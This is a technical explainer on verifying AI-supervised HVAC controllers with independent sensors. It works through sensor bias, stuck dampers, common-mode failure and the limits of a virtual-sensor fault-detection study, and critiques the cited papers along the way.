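# Checking AI-controlled buildings against physical outcomes: why a controller's own metrics miss failures, and how independent sensors find them

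## What a building controller measures and what it is meant to achieve

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps the air in a building at a suitable temperature and fresh enough to breathe. In most large buildings, computers run this equipment. These computers, the sensors they read and the motors they drive make up the building automation system (BAS). Some owners now add another layer of software, often built with machine learning, that gives the BAS a target temperature for each part of the building or controls some of the equipment directly. They usually do this to save energy. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports that buildings account for roughly 30% of the world's final energy use, and that HVAC is the largest part of that.

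Building controllers continually produce internal metrics, which are performance figures that the controller or its vendor computes from the controller's own data. An outcome is the physical result for which the owner runs the building, such as the temperature at the desks, the outdoor air that reaches a room or the energy that passes through the meter. Checking a controller against outcomes requires an independent sensor, which the controller does not read and cannot alter, and which has its own calibration and data path.

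### One loop

In a room with a radiator, a wall sensor measures the air at 19 °C. The setpoint, which is the temperature the controller is meant to hold, is 21 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, gets an error of 2 degrees, and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the motor on the hot-water valve. The valve opens, the room warms, and the sensor sends the controller a new reading. Cooling works the same way with chilled water.

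The simplest controllers only switch the heating on below one temperature and off above another. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of control methods, give a minimum swing in room temperature of 1.1 °C for this kind of control. A proportional controller is steadier. It opens the valve further as the error grows, but it settles short of the setpoint, because without some error the valve would return to its resting position. If colder weather would by itself cool the room by *d* degrees, the error that remains is

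*d* / (1 + *K* × *Kp*)

where *Kp* is how far the controller moves the valve for each degree of error, and *K* is how many degrees the room eventually gains from a full opening of the valve. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues *K* × *Kp* was 8, and a 3-degree drop outdoors left the room a third of a degree too cold.

Most HVAC loops therefore add an integral term:

valve position = *Kp* × [error + (1/*Ti*) × (error added up over time)]

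where *Ti* is a time constant that sets how strongly past error counts. The sum goes on changing as long as any error remains, so the valve goes on moving until the error is zero or the valve reaches its limit. The error in the formula is the setpoint minus the reading, and the true temperature of the room appears nowhere in it. When the thermometer is wrong, the controller adjusts the equipment until the wrong reading looks right, which is closed-loop compensation.

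The valve is only one of the things that affect a room's temperature. The simplest model in the same review adds up four flows of heat: through the walls, from the HVAC equipment, from people and machines, and from the sun. It also assumes that the whole room is at one temperature. A control loop with one sensor relies on the same assumption, so a person at a desk under a cold window may be cold even when the sensor reads the target temperature.

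### The layers above the loop

A large building has many such loops, and they depend on each other. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the example of a four-storey college building in Burnaby, Canada, with ten air-handling units. An air-handling unit is a large casing with fans, a filter, and coils that heat or cool the air passing over them. Motorised flaps called dampers set how much outdoor air the unit mixes with the air returning from the rooms. One loop controls this mixture, another the temperature of the air leaving the unit, and another the pressure in the duct. One of the ten units supplies six classrooms and an office area, and each of these zones has its own loop to regulate how much air it receives.

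The BAS connects the loops. It collects and stores readings, runs schedules, raises alarms and sends setpoints to the small controllers beside the equipment. A supervisory controller may sit above the BAS. This software chooses setpoints and schedules for the simpler loops below, typically every few minutes or less often, while the loops correct themselves much faster.

Learning software can retune an existing control loop, choose the loop's setpoint, use a building model to plan the path the loop should follow, or replace the loop and command the valve or fan itself. Sales material tends to blur these roles, though what can go wrong differs a good deal from one to another.

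Several recent systems only choose setpoints. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. One planned ahead with a model of the house, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical score. Both changed only a heat pump's thermostat setpoint. *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026), a findings report from the US General Services Administration, describes energy-management software that changed the setpoints for supply-air temperature, duct pressure and chilled water at a federal courthouse in Las Vegas. Language models are rarely used to choose setpoints. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues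 (2026) reviewed 66 studies and judged none ready for industry use, though in one a model issued setpoints in a real office.

Other systems command equipment directly. In *Lifting the veil on BrainBox AI's data architecture*, an undated interview on the vendor's own site, Calado Varela describes a commercial product that takes readings and sends commands every minute for water systems and every five minutes for air systems. It sends them over BACnet, a common language for building devices that ranks competing commands from 1 (highest) to 16. The product usually gives its commands priority 9, one step below a manual override, so a technician who stops a fan for repairs overrides the AI. Trane Technologies, an equipment maker, lists "live equipment commands" among the areas of work of its BrainBox-branded AI laboratory. Mulayim and colleagues list a 30-day research trial in Switzerland, published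 in 2025, in which a learning agent set how far heating valves opened. Ali and colleagues built an agent that outputs positions for chilled-water valves in a hotel, but so far it has run only in shadow mode on 104 units, where it computes and logs commands without carrying them out.

When software only picks setpoints, the ordinary control loop still moves the room towards the target, and a fault shows up as either a bad target or one the room never reaches. Software that positions the valve itself has no such loop beneath it, so the only protection comes from limits the designers add. In the hotel system, for example, each valve command must be within 10 percentage points of the previous one.

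### What the controller reports

The metrics that building controllers and their vendors report are much the same from one system to the next.

| Internal metric | How the controller arrives at it | Outcome it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from setpoint | Reading minus setpoint | Temperature where the people or goods are |
| Share of time in the comfort band | Readings between two limits, divided by all readings | Comfort of the occupants |
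| Alarms | Count of readings outside set limits | Sound equipment and safe rooms |
| Commands executed | Count of commands sent or acknowledged | Valves, dampers and fans that moved as intended |
| Prediction accuracy | Forecast compared with the later reading | A correct picture of how the building behaves |
| Estimated savings | Modelled energy use without the controller, minus actual use | Energy that the building did not need |
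| Reward | Weighted sum of energy and comfort terms | Everything the owner wants from the controller |

The absence of alarms is weak evidence that a building is working properly. *On-Line Monitoring and Fault Detection of Control System Performance* (Seem, House and Monroe, 1999) describes a problem that any system with fixed alarm limits still has. Narrow limits cause so many false alarms that operators learn to ignore them, while wide limits miss real faults.

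A controller's command count doesn't show whether the equipment responded. BrainBox AI's *Advancing AI for reduced building energy consumption* advertises almost two million commands a day to individual HVAC components, a number that would stay the same if some of those components had seized. A status flag can also misreport what the software itself is doing. Tests of the hotel system by Ali and colleagues caught such an error before it reached the building. In those tests, 78 of the 104 units showed as active while the program that issued commands was sending none.

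The same vendor claims 96% accuracy for its forecasts of room temperature up to six hours ahead. Such scores normally compare a forecast with later readings from the building's sensor. If a thermometer always reads 2 degrees high, the same error is in both the readings used to train the model and the readings used to score it, so it does not affect the score. Good forecasts are useful for control, but they are poor evidence of the true temperature.

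Savings are harder still, because nobody can run one building under two controllers on the same day. The usual estimate is

savings = *E*(baseline) − *E*(measured)

in which the second term comes from a meter and the first from a baseline model, an estimate of the energy the building would have used without the new controller. Any error in the model goes straight into the savings. In the Indiana house the learning controller saved an estimated 20.9% of heat-pump energy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. That is a month of careful measurement by researchers, and the true figure could still be trivial or very large. The house was also cooler under this controller, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, which no energy figure would have revealed.

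The reward combines such terms into the single number that a learning controller is trained to increase, so it has the weaknesses of each term.

Internal metrics are still useful because they cost almost nothing, arrive within minutes, and cover the whole building. Calado Varela reports between 100 and 20,000 data points per site. Independent instruments can't match that coverage and can only sample, so it matters to know where the metrics are likely to differ from the physical outcomes.

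### How metric and outcome part

A controller's measurements can fail to reflect the outcomes that matter in four ways. First, the sensor may be wrong, as when an ageing thermostat shows 21 °C in a hall that is really at 19 °C. Second, the system may report a command as carried out when it was not. A heating app may show a radiator as "on", for example, while its valve is stuck shut. Third, the controller may rely on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A thermostat may correctly show 21 °C in the hall while a child sleeps behind a closed door in a bedroom at 17 °C. Fourth, the controller's objective may leave out an outcome. An air conditioner whose only target is temperature may hold a bedroom at 24 °C but let it grow damp.

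Each failure needs a different check. A second thermometer beside the thermostat exposes the ageing sensor, but the bedroom needs a thermometer of its own. The stuck valve can be detected by measuring at the radiator, beyond the valve. The damp bedroom is the hardest case, because more accurate sensors will not help until a person decides that humidity matters and starts to measure it.

### Degrees of independence

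The least independent check is another sensor in the same building automation system (BAS). A second thermometer will show that the first has aged, but the two share a network, a clock and a database. The supervisory software may also use the second thermometer's readings, which makes them another input to control.

A battery-powered logger with its own memory goes further by keeping its data path separate from the BAS, so it still works when the BAS loses data, scales a reading wrongly or assigns it to the wrong room. Assigning a reading to the wrong room is a realistic fault, since Neubauer and colleagues list inconsistent names and missing descriptions for data points among the main obstacles to using building data.

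Whoever holds the data decides which days to exclude, which rooms to sample and when to recalibrate. A vendor whose contract depends on savings has an interest in all of these decisions, so having someone else own the data also helps guard against biased choices. Outside ownership is not enough on its own, because even an auditor with no stake in the result will be working with the BAS's errors if the data are exported from it.

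Commercial safeguards often rank low on this scale. Calado Varela describes BrainBox AI's "Guardian", an automated check that looks for anomalies and can return control to the building's original system. It is a sensible safety feature, but it is part of the AI architecture it checks. The company's savings tests are better designed. They alternate between normal and optimised operation in random order, which keeps the effect of a mild week from being counted as a saving, but the company runs them itself.

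Ali and colleagues state the principle well: "verify with an instrument the system cannot touch". Their baseline model takes no signal from the forecaster or from the agent that positions the valves, but it shares much of their data path. All three run on the same small computer, and the service that communicates with the BAS also records the baseline model's results. Independent instruments also need maintenance. At the hotel where the agent runs in shadow mode, the energy meter was awaiting repair, so the study had no energy result to report.

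The degree of independence between a check and the thing it checks matters because of common-mode failure, in which both fail for the same reason. For example, two thermometers can both read too high because they hang in the same patch of afternoon sun, or both be wrong because a technician calibrated them against the same faulty reference. If someone swaps two room labels in the database, the controller and the monitoring screen will show matching readings from the wrong room.

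A simple model from reliability engineering shows how much this matters. Suppose each sensor is wrong with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of these failures comes from a cause that strikes all the sensors together. The chance that two sensors are both wrong is then

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* at 5% and no shared cause, both sensors are wrong 0.25% of the time. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the figure rises to 0.70%. A third sensor of the same kind lowers it to 0.51%, but adding more can't bring it below 0.50%, the rate of shared failures. These numbers are illustrative, and the shared fraction, *β*, is usually unknown in a real building. Any shared cause sets such a floor, and the way to lower it is to make the check differ from the controller in make, location, power supply and calibration reference.

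## A supply-air thermometer that reads wrong

When an air-handling unit is cooling, it sends air at a set temperature, often about 13 °C, down a duct that serves many rooms. The controller adjusts the chilled-water valve based on the reading of one thermometer in that duct. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, every room on the duct gets air that is 2 degrees too cold, while the operator's screen still shows 13 °C.

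### How the loop hides the error

Write *x* for the true temperature of the supply air, *b* for the sensor bias, which is a constant error in the reading, and *y* for the reading itself. Then

*y* = *x* + *b*

The controller has only *y* to compare with the setpoint *r*. A cooling valve opens when the reading is above the setpoint, the reverse of a heating valve, but the integral term works in the same way, so the loop comes to rest only when *y* = *r*, which means that

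*x* = *r* − *b*

With a setpoint of 13 °C and a bias of +2 °C, the air settles at 11 °C. The controller computes an error of *r* − *y* = 0, while the true error, *r* − *x*, is 2 °C, equal to the bias. Better tuning only makes the loop reach 11 °C sooner. A supervisory controller above the loop can't detect the error either, because it sends a setpoint of 13 °C and receives a reading of 13 °C.

The loop hides drift, a bias that grows with time, almost as completely. If the bias grows at a steady rate *c*, the valve lags slightly behind it, and the reported error settles at a size of

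*c* × *Ti* / (*K* × *Kp*)

where *Ti* and *Kp* are the controller's settings, as before, and *K* is now the change in supply-air temperature from a full opening of the valve. For a thermometer that drifts by 1 degree a year, with a *Ti* of five minutes and a *K* × *Kp* of 1, this comes to about a hundred-thousandth of a degree. No practical alarm limit would catch it.

### Where the extra cooling goes

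Suppose the unit moves one cubic metre of air a second. Cooling that much air by 1 degree takes about 1.2 kW, ignoring condensation. If the mixture of outdoor and return air reaches the coil at 18 °C, the coil should cool it by 5 degrees, which takes 6 kW. With the biased thermometer, the valve opens wider and the coil cools the air by 7 degrees. This takes 8.4 kW, which is 40% more cooling for the same thermometer reading.

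Many rooms then need heat to offset the extra cooling. A terminal box at the end of the duct regulates how much air each zone receives, and many boxes also contain a reheat coil. When a room needs little cooling, the box cuts the flow to the minimum for ventilation and the coil warms the remaining air. If the rooms need air at 17 °C, the coils must now warm it by 6 degrees instead of 4, which takes another 2.4 kW. The owner pays for this heat and for the 2.4 kW of cooling it cancels, while the room thermometers correctly show every room at its target temperature.

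Warm rooms, by contrast, need less air when the air is colder. A room at 22 °C needs 9/11 of the normal flow in this case, or 18% less. If the share of outdoor air in the mixture stays the same, the room also gets 18% less outdoor air, so its air is staler even though its temperature is right.

The controller can fully compensate for the bias only while the valve has room to move. Suppose the coil can cool the air by at most 15 degrees, and on a hot day the mixed air is at 27 °C. Even with the valve fully open, the supply air can't fall below 12 °C. The thermometer then shows 14 °C, and the controller reports an error of 1 degree. But the BAS reports that the air is too warm when it is really a degree too cold, so an operator might well suspect a dirty coil or a weak chiller. In this example, a missed setpoint is evidence of a bad thermometer only when the mixed air is between 26 and 28 °C.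 Below that range the biased loop still appears to meet its setpoint, and above it even a healthy loop would miss.

A thermometer that reads 2 degrees low makes the controller close the valve until the supply air has warmed to 15 °C. Whenever the mixed air is colder than that, the valve is fully shut and can't raise the temperature any further. This happens in ordinary cool weather, so a thermometer that reads low should be easier to catch than one that reads high. Occupants may also notice, because a room at 22 °C now needs 29% more air for the same cooling and gets too warm if its box is already near maximum flow.

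### What faulty sensors do to energy and comfort

Li, Im and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated sensor errors in a two-storey test building with ten zones, a rooftop air-handling unit and electric reheat (*Sensor Incipient Fault Impacts on Building Energy Performance*, 2023). The simulated building used control sequences recommended in Guideline 36, published by the engineering society ASHRAE. The researchers ran 3,600 simulated years with errors in five kinds of sensor, including the zone thermometers and the rooftop unit's supply-air thermometer. Compared with the same building with perfect sensors, whole-site energy use ranged from 3.3% lower to 18.1% higher, cooling energy from 11.5% lower to 65.0% higher, and heating energy from 66.5% lower to 314.4% higher.

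The heating figure doesn't fit the others. The paper's highest heating total plus its lowest totals for cooling and fans comes to 9% more than its highest total for the whole site. Either the paper counts heating differently in the heating and site totals, or one of the totals is wrong. The site figure is therefore safer to quote, though it still needs care.

The researchers set out to study incipient faults, which grow slowly, but the errors they describe do not grow. At every time step the program drew a new error from a normal distribution centred on zero. *Preliminary Sensitivity Analysis for Sensors Impacts on Building Control Performance* (Li, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), a laboratory report on the same work, gives the standard deviation as 1 °C for the temperature sensors, with a smaller random error of 0.1 °C on top. Such errors change from minute to minute and average almost zero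 over a year. They resemble a noisy sensor more than a drifting one, and a control loop compensates fully for a slow error but can't keep up with a fast one. It is also hard to see why energy use should differ by a fifth among 3,600 years of such noise, unless the runs varied in some way that the paper leaves out. The study is reasonable evidence that sensor errors can be expensive, but we can learn little from it about drift.

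The researchers measured comfort with the predicted percentage dissatisfied, an index that estimates what share of people would be uncomfortable in given conditions. The 2022 report calls the effect on comfort substantial, but the 2023 paper only ranks the errors by how much they mattered and gives no comfort figure. In the two zones the researchers analysed, random errors had more influence than bias. The supply-air and outdoor-air thermometers mattered about equally for the rooftop unit's cooling power.

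A later simulation of the same building is closer to the duct thermometer case because its bias is constant. Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Deployment in the Performance of ASHRAE Guideline 36*, made every zone thermometer read 1 °C too high or 1 °C too low. They estimated how much energy the building would save if the controller adjusted the supply-air setpoint, as Guideline 36 recommends, instead of fixing it at 12.8 °C. Across six cases, the annual saving ranged from 14% to 36%. When the thermometers read too high, the rooms were too cold, as *x* = *r* − *b* predicts, but the building used less energy in total. The simulated building was unoccupied and mostly needed heating, so keeping the rooms colder reduced the heat that the reheat coils had to supply.

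The baseline for all six cases was a building with accurate thermometers, so part of the larger savings came from colder rooms. An energy meter would have recorded a real reduction and the BAS would have shown the rooms at their setpoints, so a vendor could have reported a success in good faith.

A supply-duct thermometer that reads too high tends to waste energy, while a room thermometer that reads too high can save it. *A Simulation Based Approach to Impact Assessment of Physical Faults*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also found that the effect of a fault depends on the control sequence and the season. Operators therefore can't identify a bad thermometer from an unusual energy bill alone, or rule one out because the bill is normal.

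Guideline 36 gives some protection against a biased thermometer in the duct. Its "trim and respond" logic raises the supply-air setpoint in small steps until several zones request colder air. If the bias makes the air too cold, the zones send fewer requests and the setpoint climbs, possibly by enough to cancel the bias. The clue would then be an unusually high setpoint. But the setpoint also has an upper limit that depends on the weather. In the 2023 simulations it stayed at 12 °C whenever the outdoor temperature was above 21 °C, which would leave no room for this correction in summer.

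### Looking for the fault in the other sensors

The controller has to adjust something to keep the biased reading looking normal, and that adjustment leaves traces elsewhere. In *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, Chahine and Noura (2026) tried to detect the fault from those traces.

Chahine and Noura used a public collection of HVAC faults from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems* (Granderson, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes 257 fault cases in seven types of equipment, with 8 billion data samples, most of them from simulation. The simulation imitates a biased thermometer by adding a constant, the *b* in the equation above, to the sensor's output. Chahine and Noura chose a simulated air-handling unit in Chicago weather, with 30 variables recorded every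 minute. They used one fault-free year, four years in which the supply-air thermometer was wrong by +2, +4, −2 or −4 °C, and seven years with stuck or leaking dampers and valves.

The source of the four biased years is somewhat uncertain. Granderson and colleagues list a bias in this air handler's outdoor-air thermometer but none in its supply-air thermometer. Chahine and Noura report that the collection held four supply-air files, and that its four outdoor-air files were copies of the fault-free year, which they attribute to a packaging error. The collection's page (Granderson, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *LBNL Fault Detection and Diagnostics Datasets*) lists an update in February 2024, after the description came out, so the contents may have changed. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the results, but anyone who repeats the work should first check which sensor's readings are biased in the files.

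The supply-air readings mask the bias because they stay within the same range with and without it, even at 4 degrees. But the way they vary with the temperature of the mixed air upstream of the coil changes. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (exactly together). The correlation between supply-air and mixed-air temperature was −0.33 in the fault-free year. It fell to −0.74 with a bias of +2 °C, and rose to +0.86 and +0.96 with biases of −2 and −4 °C.

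Positive correlations are expected when the valve can close no further. When the thermometer reads low, the controller shuts the valve, and the supply-air temperature then follows the mixed-air temperature. In the simulation, a cooling valve stuck half open produced much the same pattern, with a correlation of +0.92 in January. But in July the correlation was between roughly 0 and +0.3 in every version of the building, whether or not the thermometer was biased. A monitor relying on this pair of sensors alone would miss the fault for part of the summer.

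Chahine and Noura also tried a check based on physics. The temperature of the mixed air should be

*T*(mixed) = *α* × *T*(outdoor) + (1 − *α*) × *T*(return)

where *α* is the share of outdoor air, which they took from the damper position. The residual is the difference between the measured mixed-air temperature and this prediction. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty day gets a higher fault score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect separation. Their text gives the energy-balance residual an AUC of 0.33 to 0.53 for the biased thermometer. According to their table of results, the four biases actually scored between 0.49 and 0.53, and the 0.33 belongs to a stuck damper. Either way the check is useless for this fault, and the reason is simple: the supply-air temperature does not appear in the equation.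 A balance across the cooling coil would include it, but would require measuring the heat that the water carries away and allowing for condensation.

### How the virtual sensors work

A virtual sensor uses readings from physical sensors to estimate another quantity (Zhang, Leach and colleagues, 2021, *Sensor impact evaluation and verification for fault detection and diagnostics*). Chahine and Noura built one for each thermometer inside the air-handling system so they could compare every reading with a prediction. Their method has five steps.

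1. A program reads a description of the equipment in BRICK, a standard vocabulary for building data, and picks out eight thermometers: supply air, mixed air, return air and five zones. It skips the outdoor thermometer, because readings from inside a building can't predict the weather well. For each thermometer it gathers the other data points as inputs, among them valve and damper positions, airflows and fan power, and adds the hour, weekday, month and whether the building is occupied.
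2. For each thermometer, a model learns to predict the reading from these inputs. The model, LightGBM, adds up 300 small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It trains on the first 80% of the fault-free year, in occupied hours only.
3. The program runs the models on the last 20% of the fault-free year and records the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the residual's size for each thermometer.
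4. It then scores new data minute by minute as *z* = (|*y* − *ŷ*| − *μ*) / *σ*, where *ŷ* is the predicted reading. It averages *z* over the occupied minutes of the day, and the highest average among the eight thermometers becomes the day's score.
5. It flags the day as faulty if that score is above 3.

In the fault-free year, the model for the supply-air thermometer had a mean error of about 0.02 °C with a standard deviation of 0.08 °C. A score of 3 therefore means that the reading and the prediction differ by an average of 0.27 °C over the day.

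| Bias of the supply-air thermometer | AUC, energy-balance residual | AUC, virtual sensors | Share of faulty days flagged | Thermometer with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 °C | 0.494 | 0.9992 | 0.833 | Mixed air |
| +4 °C | 0.491 | 1.000 | 0.983 | Supply air |
| −2 °C | 0.510 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Mixed air |
| −4 °C | 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Supply air |

Recall is the share of faulty days that a detector flags. The figures are consistent with the detector missing ten of 60 faulty days at +2 °C. A missed day matters little if the fault persists, because the detector can still flag it the next day. The thermometer that read high was harder to detect than the one that read low, as expected from the valve's limits. When Chahine and Noura retrained the models with ten different random starting values, the AUC at +2 °C never fell below 0.9975, but recall ranged from 0.783 to 1.0.

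The residual can signal a bias but doesn't measure its size. With a +2 °C bias, the supply-air thermometer's typical daily score was about 3.2, equivalent to a residual of 0.28 °C, or a seventh of the real error. This is probably because a healthy supply-air reading is nearly always close to its setpoint, so a model can predict it accurately without learning much about the flow of heat. Other methods try to estimate the bias. Chahine and Noura cite 2020 work by Yoon that corrected a +2 °C error to within 0.2 °C, also in simulation.

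### How far the result can be trusted

All the data came from simulation. Real sensors are noisy and lose data, and people in real buildings open windows. Chahine and Noura say the next priority is a test on a working building. They also tested only constant biases in temperature sensors. Zhang and colleagues list three other kinds of sensor fault (drift, loss of precision and complete failure), and there is no evidence yet on how the method handles them.

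The method was tested on the last 20% of the year, roughly mid-October to the end of December. This period was favourable because the biases strongly disturb the link between supply-air and mixed-air temperature then. The method was not tested in July and August, when that link is weakest. Chahine and Noura argue that other pairs of sensors will still carry a signal in summer, which is plausible but untested.

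The detector raised no false alarms, but it was tested on the same healthy days used to calculate *μ* and *σ*. The average score on those days is zero by construction, so a low rate of false alarms was close to guaranteed. Even at face value, no false alarms in 60 days is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% a day. In a building with ten air-handling units, that could mean a false alarm every other day, which is enough to teach operators to ignore the alarms. Seem and colleagues warned of the same problem with fixed alarm limits.

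Finding the faulty thermometer was harder than detecting that something was wrong. When the supply-air thermometer was biased by ±2 °C, it had the second-highest score, behind the accurate mixed-air thermometer. Chahine and Noura conclude that the top-ranked sensor matches the expected location in every scenario, but their table contradicts this. A technician who followed the ranking would test a good thermometer, find nothing wrong and perhaps dismiss the alarm. The method is better at telling a bad sensor from a stuck damper or valve, because under a sensor fault the actuators still move to the positions the controller commands.

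Principal component analysis, a much older technique, did at least as well on the air handler. It finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in healthy data, then rebuilds new data from those combinations alone. A poor match between the rebuilt and original data suggests a fault. The technique reached an AUC of 1.0 for all four biases, slightly better than the virtual sensors at +2 °C. It gives only one score for the whole unit, so it can't identify the faulty sensor, but the virtual sensors identified the wrong one at ±2 °C.

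The virtual sensors' advantage came from a second simulated system, a fan coil unit, which heats and cools the air of a single room. On this system, they scored 1.0 for all four biases in the room thermometer, while principal component analysis, the older method, scored between 0.63 and 0.90. For a cooling valve stuck half open, the virtual sensors scored 0.979 and principal component analysis scored 1.0.

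The fan coil unit has two thermometers measuring practically the same air, one in the room and one in the return air. Doubling the bias from +2 °C to +4 °C doubled the highest score, from 53 to 106. On the air handler, where no second thermometer measures the supply air, doubling the positive bias raised the typical daily score only from 4.6 to 6.9. The fan coil unit's model seems to have been largely comparing the two thermometers, which is a sound way to detect a biased one but requires the second instrument. Even then, the return-air thermometer had the highest score, although the biased one was in the room.

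### Whether a virtual sensor is independent

Chahine and Noura's virtual sensors meet none of the conditions for an independent sensor. They use the controller's own readings and commands as inputs, get their data through the BAS, and are calibrated against the thermometer they are meant to check.

The problem with calibration is the most serious. Suppose the thermometer already had a bias *b*₀ while the model was learning. Even a perfect model would then learn to predict *x* + *b*₀, and if the bias is now *b*₁, the residual is

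*y* − *ŷ* = (*x* + *b*₁) − (*x* + *b*₀) = *b*₁ − *b*₀

The virtual sensor can show only how much the bias has changed since training. A thermometer that has read 2 degrees high since it was installed gives a residual of zero, and the air stays at 11 °C. Chahine and Noura acknowledge that a model trained on faulty data will learn the fault as normal, but they did not measure how much this weakens detection.

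Chahine and Noura suggest that models may need periodic retraining as equipment ages and seasons change, but retraining can bring the same problem back. If a thermometer drifts by 1 °C a year and the model is retrained on recent data every three months, the gap between *b*₁ and *b*₀ never exceeds 0.25 °C. That is just below the 0.27 °C needed to flag a day, so the bias could grow for years without an alarm. In practice the gap would be even smaller, because the model on the air handler picked up only a seventh of the bias.

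The model is also weak at detecting common-mode failures. If every thermometer in the unit has had the same calibration error since before training, the model learns to treat their matching but wrong readings as normal.

A virtual sensor still has an advantage over an alarm on a single reading because it draws on the mixed-air thermometer, the valve and the airflow meters, which are separate devices and unlikely to all go wrong in the same way on the same day. The method can therefore catch a bias that appears suddenly after a fault-free training period. Training all eight models took under two minutes on one processor core, and the building needed no new hardware, so virtual sensors are a good way to decide where to send a technician with a reference thermometer.

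The technician is also needed before training starts. Chahine and Noura recommend training on data from a commissioning period, or from another period that an inspection has confirmed was free of faults. For the supply-air thermometer, the inspection has to include a measurement in the duct with a separate instrument, because if the thermometer has been biased since the first day, the BAS has no record of correct readings to compare against.

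## An outdoor-air damper that does not move as commanded

A controller with accurate thermometers can still fail if the equipment doesn't follow its commands. The damper that lets outdoor air into an air-handling unit is an important example because the building gets its fresh air and some of its cheapest cooling through it.

### From command to airflow

When outside air is cool enough, a building can use it for cooling instead of running a chiller. The dampers and control logic that do this are called an economizer. As the outdoor-air damper opens, a second damper closes off the return air, so the total flow stays about the same. In hot or very cold weather, the outdoor damper returns to a minimum position that admits only the fresh air the occupants need. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.4 Air Economizer Controls Acceptance*, a guide to California's 2016 building energy code, lists economizers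 as required on cooling systems above about 16 kW. The economizers must be able to supply the full design airflow from outdoors.

A command passes through several parts before it changes the airflow. The controller sends a signal, often between 0 and 10 volts, to a motor on the side of the unit, and the motor turns a shaft. A linkage, which may be a crank and rod or a clamp, connects this shaft to the axle of the damper blades. As the blades turn, the fan draws more or less outdoor air between them.

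If the clamp works loose, the motor can turn through its whole range while the blades stay where they were. Whether the operator can see this depends on where the BAS gets its position reading. Some units have no position sensor, so the screen repeats the command. Others have one inside the motor housing. If the linkage slips, that sensor can correctly measure the motor at 60%, and the screen will show 60%, while the blades may be almost shut.

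| Source of the reading | Dead motor | Slipped linkage | Blades that leak when shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, repeated on the screen | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Sensor in the motor | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Sensor on the blade axle | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Measurement of the air itself | Caught | Caught | Caught |

A damper's position indicator can be wrong even when every part works. In *Self-Correcting HVAC Controls Project Final Report* (2009), Fernandez, Brambley and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory rescaled the damper's 0–10 volt command to 0–100 and used it to indicate how far the damper was open. But the blades on their test unit didn't move until the command passed 20, so at a command of 15 the indicator would have shown a fully shut damper as 15% open.

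Mistaking a command for a position also contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open. A control-room lamp went out when the valve's solenoid lost power. This meant only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. A thermometer on the pipe beyond the valve read high, but the valve had leaked before the accident, so the operators had come to expect high readings there.

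ASHE's *Perform Economizer Maintenance* (2020), a guide for hospital engineers, recommends checking the BAS history for a damper that stays at one percentage instead of varying. This easy first step can find a seized damper if its motor has a position sensor. It can't find a slipped linkage if the recorded position comes from the motor, because that reading keeps varying normally. It can also flag a healthy damper, which may stay at its minimum position for weeks in summer. Chahine and Noura's method compares command with position to tell a bad sensor from a stuck damper. In a real building, it would also miss a slipped linkage unless the position reading came from the blades.

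### Working out the outdoor air from three temperatures

An airflow meter would settle the matter, but Fernandez and colleagues note that air handlers seldom have one because such meters are complex and fairly expensive. Three thermometers can do much of the same work. The share of outdoor air in the mixture is

outdoor-air fraction = (*T*(return) − *T*(mixed)) / (*T*(return) − *T*(outdoor))

This is the earlier mixing equation rearranged, so that the fraction comes from the temperatures and doesn't rely on the damper's position reading.

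Suppose the return air is at 23 °C, the mixed air at 20 °C and the outdoor air at 8 °C. Outdoor air then makes up 3/15, or 20%, of the mixed air. If the BAS shows the damper commanded to 60%, and that command normally produces 60% outdoor air, two-thirds of the expected outdoor air is missing.

At 60% the mixture would have been at 14 °C, so the cooling coil has to cool the air by an extra 6 degrees. For a unit that moves one cubic metre of air a second, this takes about 7.2 kW of cooling, which the outdoor air would otherwise have provided. As with a biased thermometer, the chilled-water valve opens further to compensate, so the supply air and the rooms stay at their setpoints.

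The calculation is only as good as the thermometers. If *D* is the difference between return and outdoor temperature and *f* is the true fraction, a small error *e* in one reading shifts the answer by about

- *e* / *D* for the mixed-air thermometer
- (1 − *f*) × *e* / *D* for the return-air thermometer
- *f* × *e* / *D* for the outdoor-air thermometer

In the example, *D* is 15 °C, so an error of 1 °C in the mixed-air reading shifts the answer by about 7 points, to 13% or 27%, both still far from 60%. The same error shifts the answer by about 5 points if it is in the return-air reading, and by just over 1 point if it is in the outdoor-air reading.

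When the outdoor air is only 3 °C cooler than the return air, a 1 °C error in the mixed-air reading shifts the calculated outdoor-air fraction by 33 percentage points. A true 20% could be calculated as 53%, or as an impossible −13%. Raising the fraction from 20% to 60% would change the mixed-air temperature by only 1.2 °C, compared with 6 °C in the first example. The check is therefore useful in cold weather but nearly useless on mild days, when an economizer may still be saving energy.

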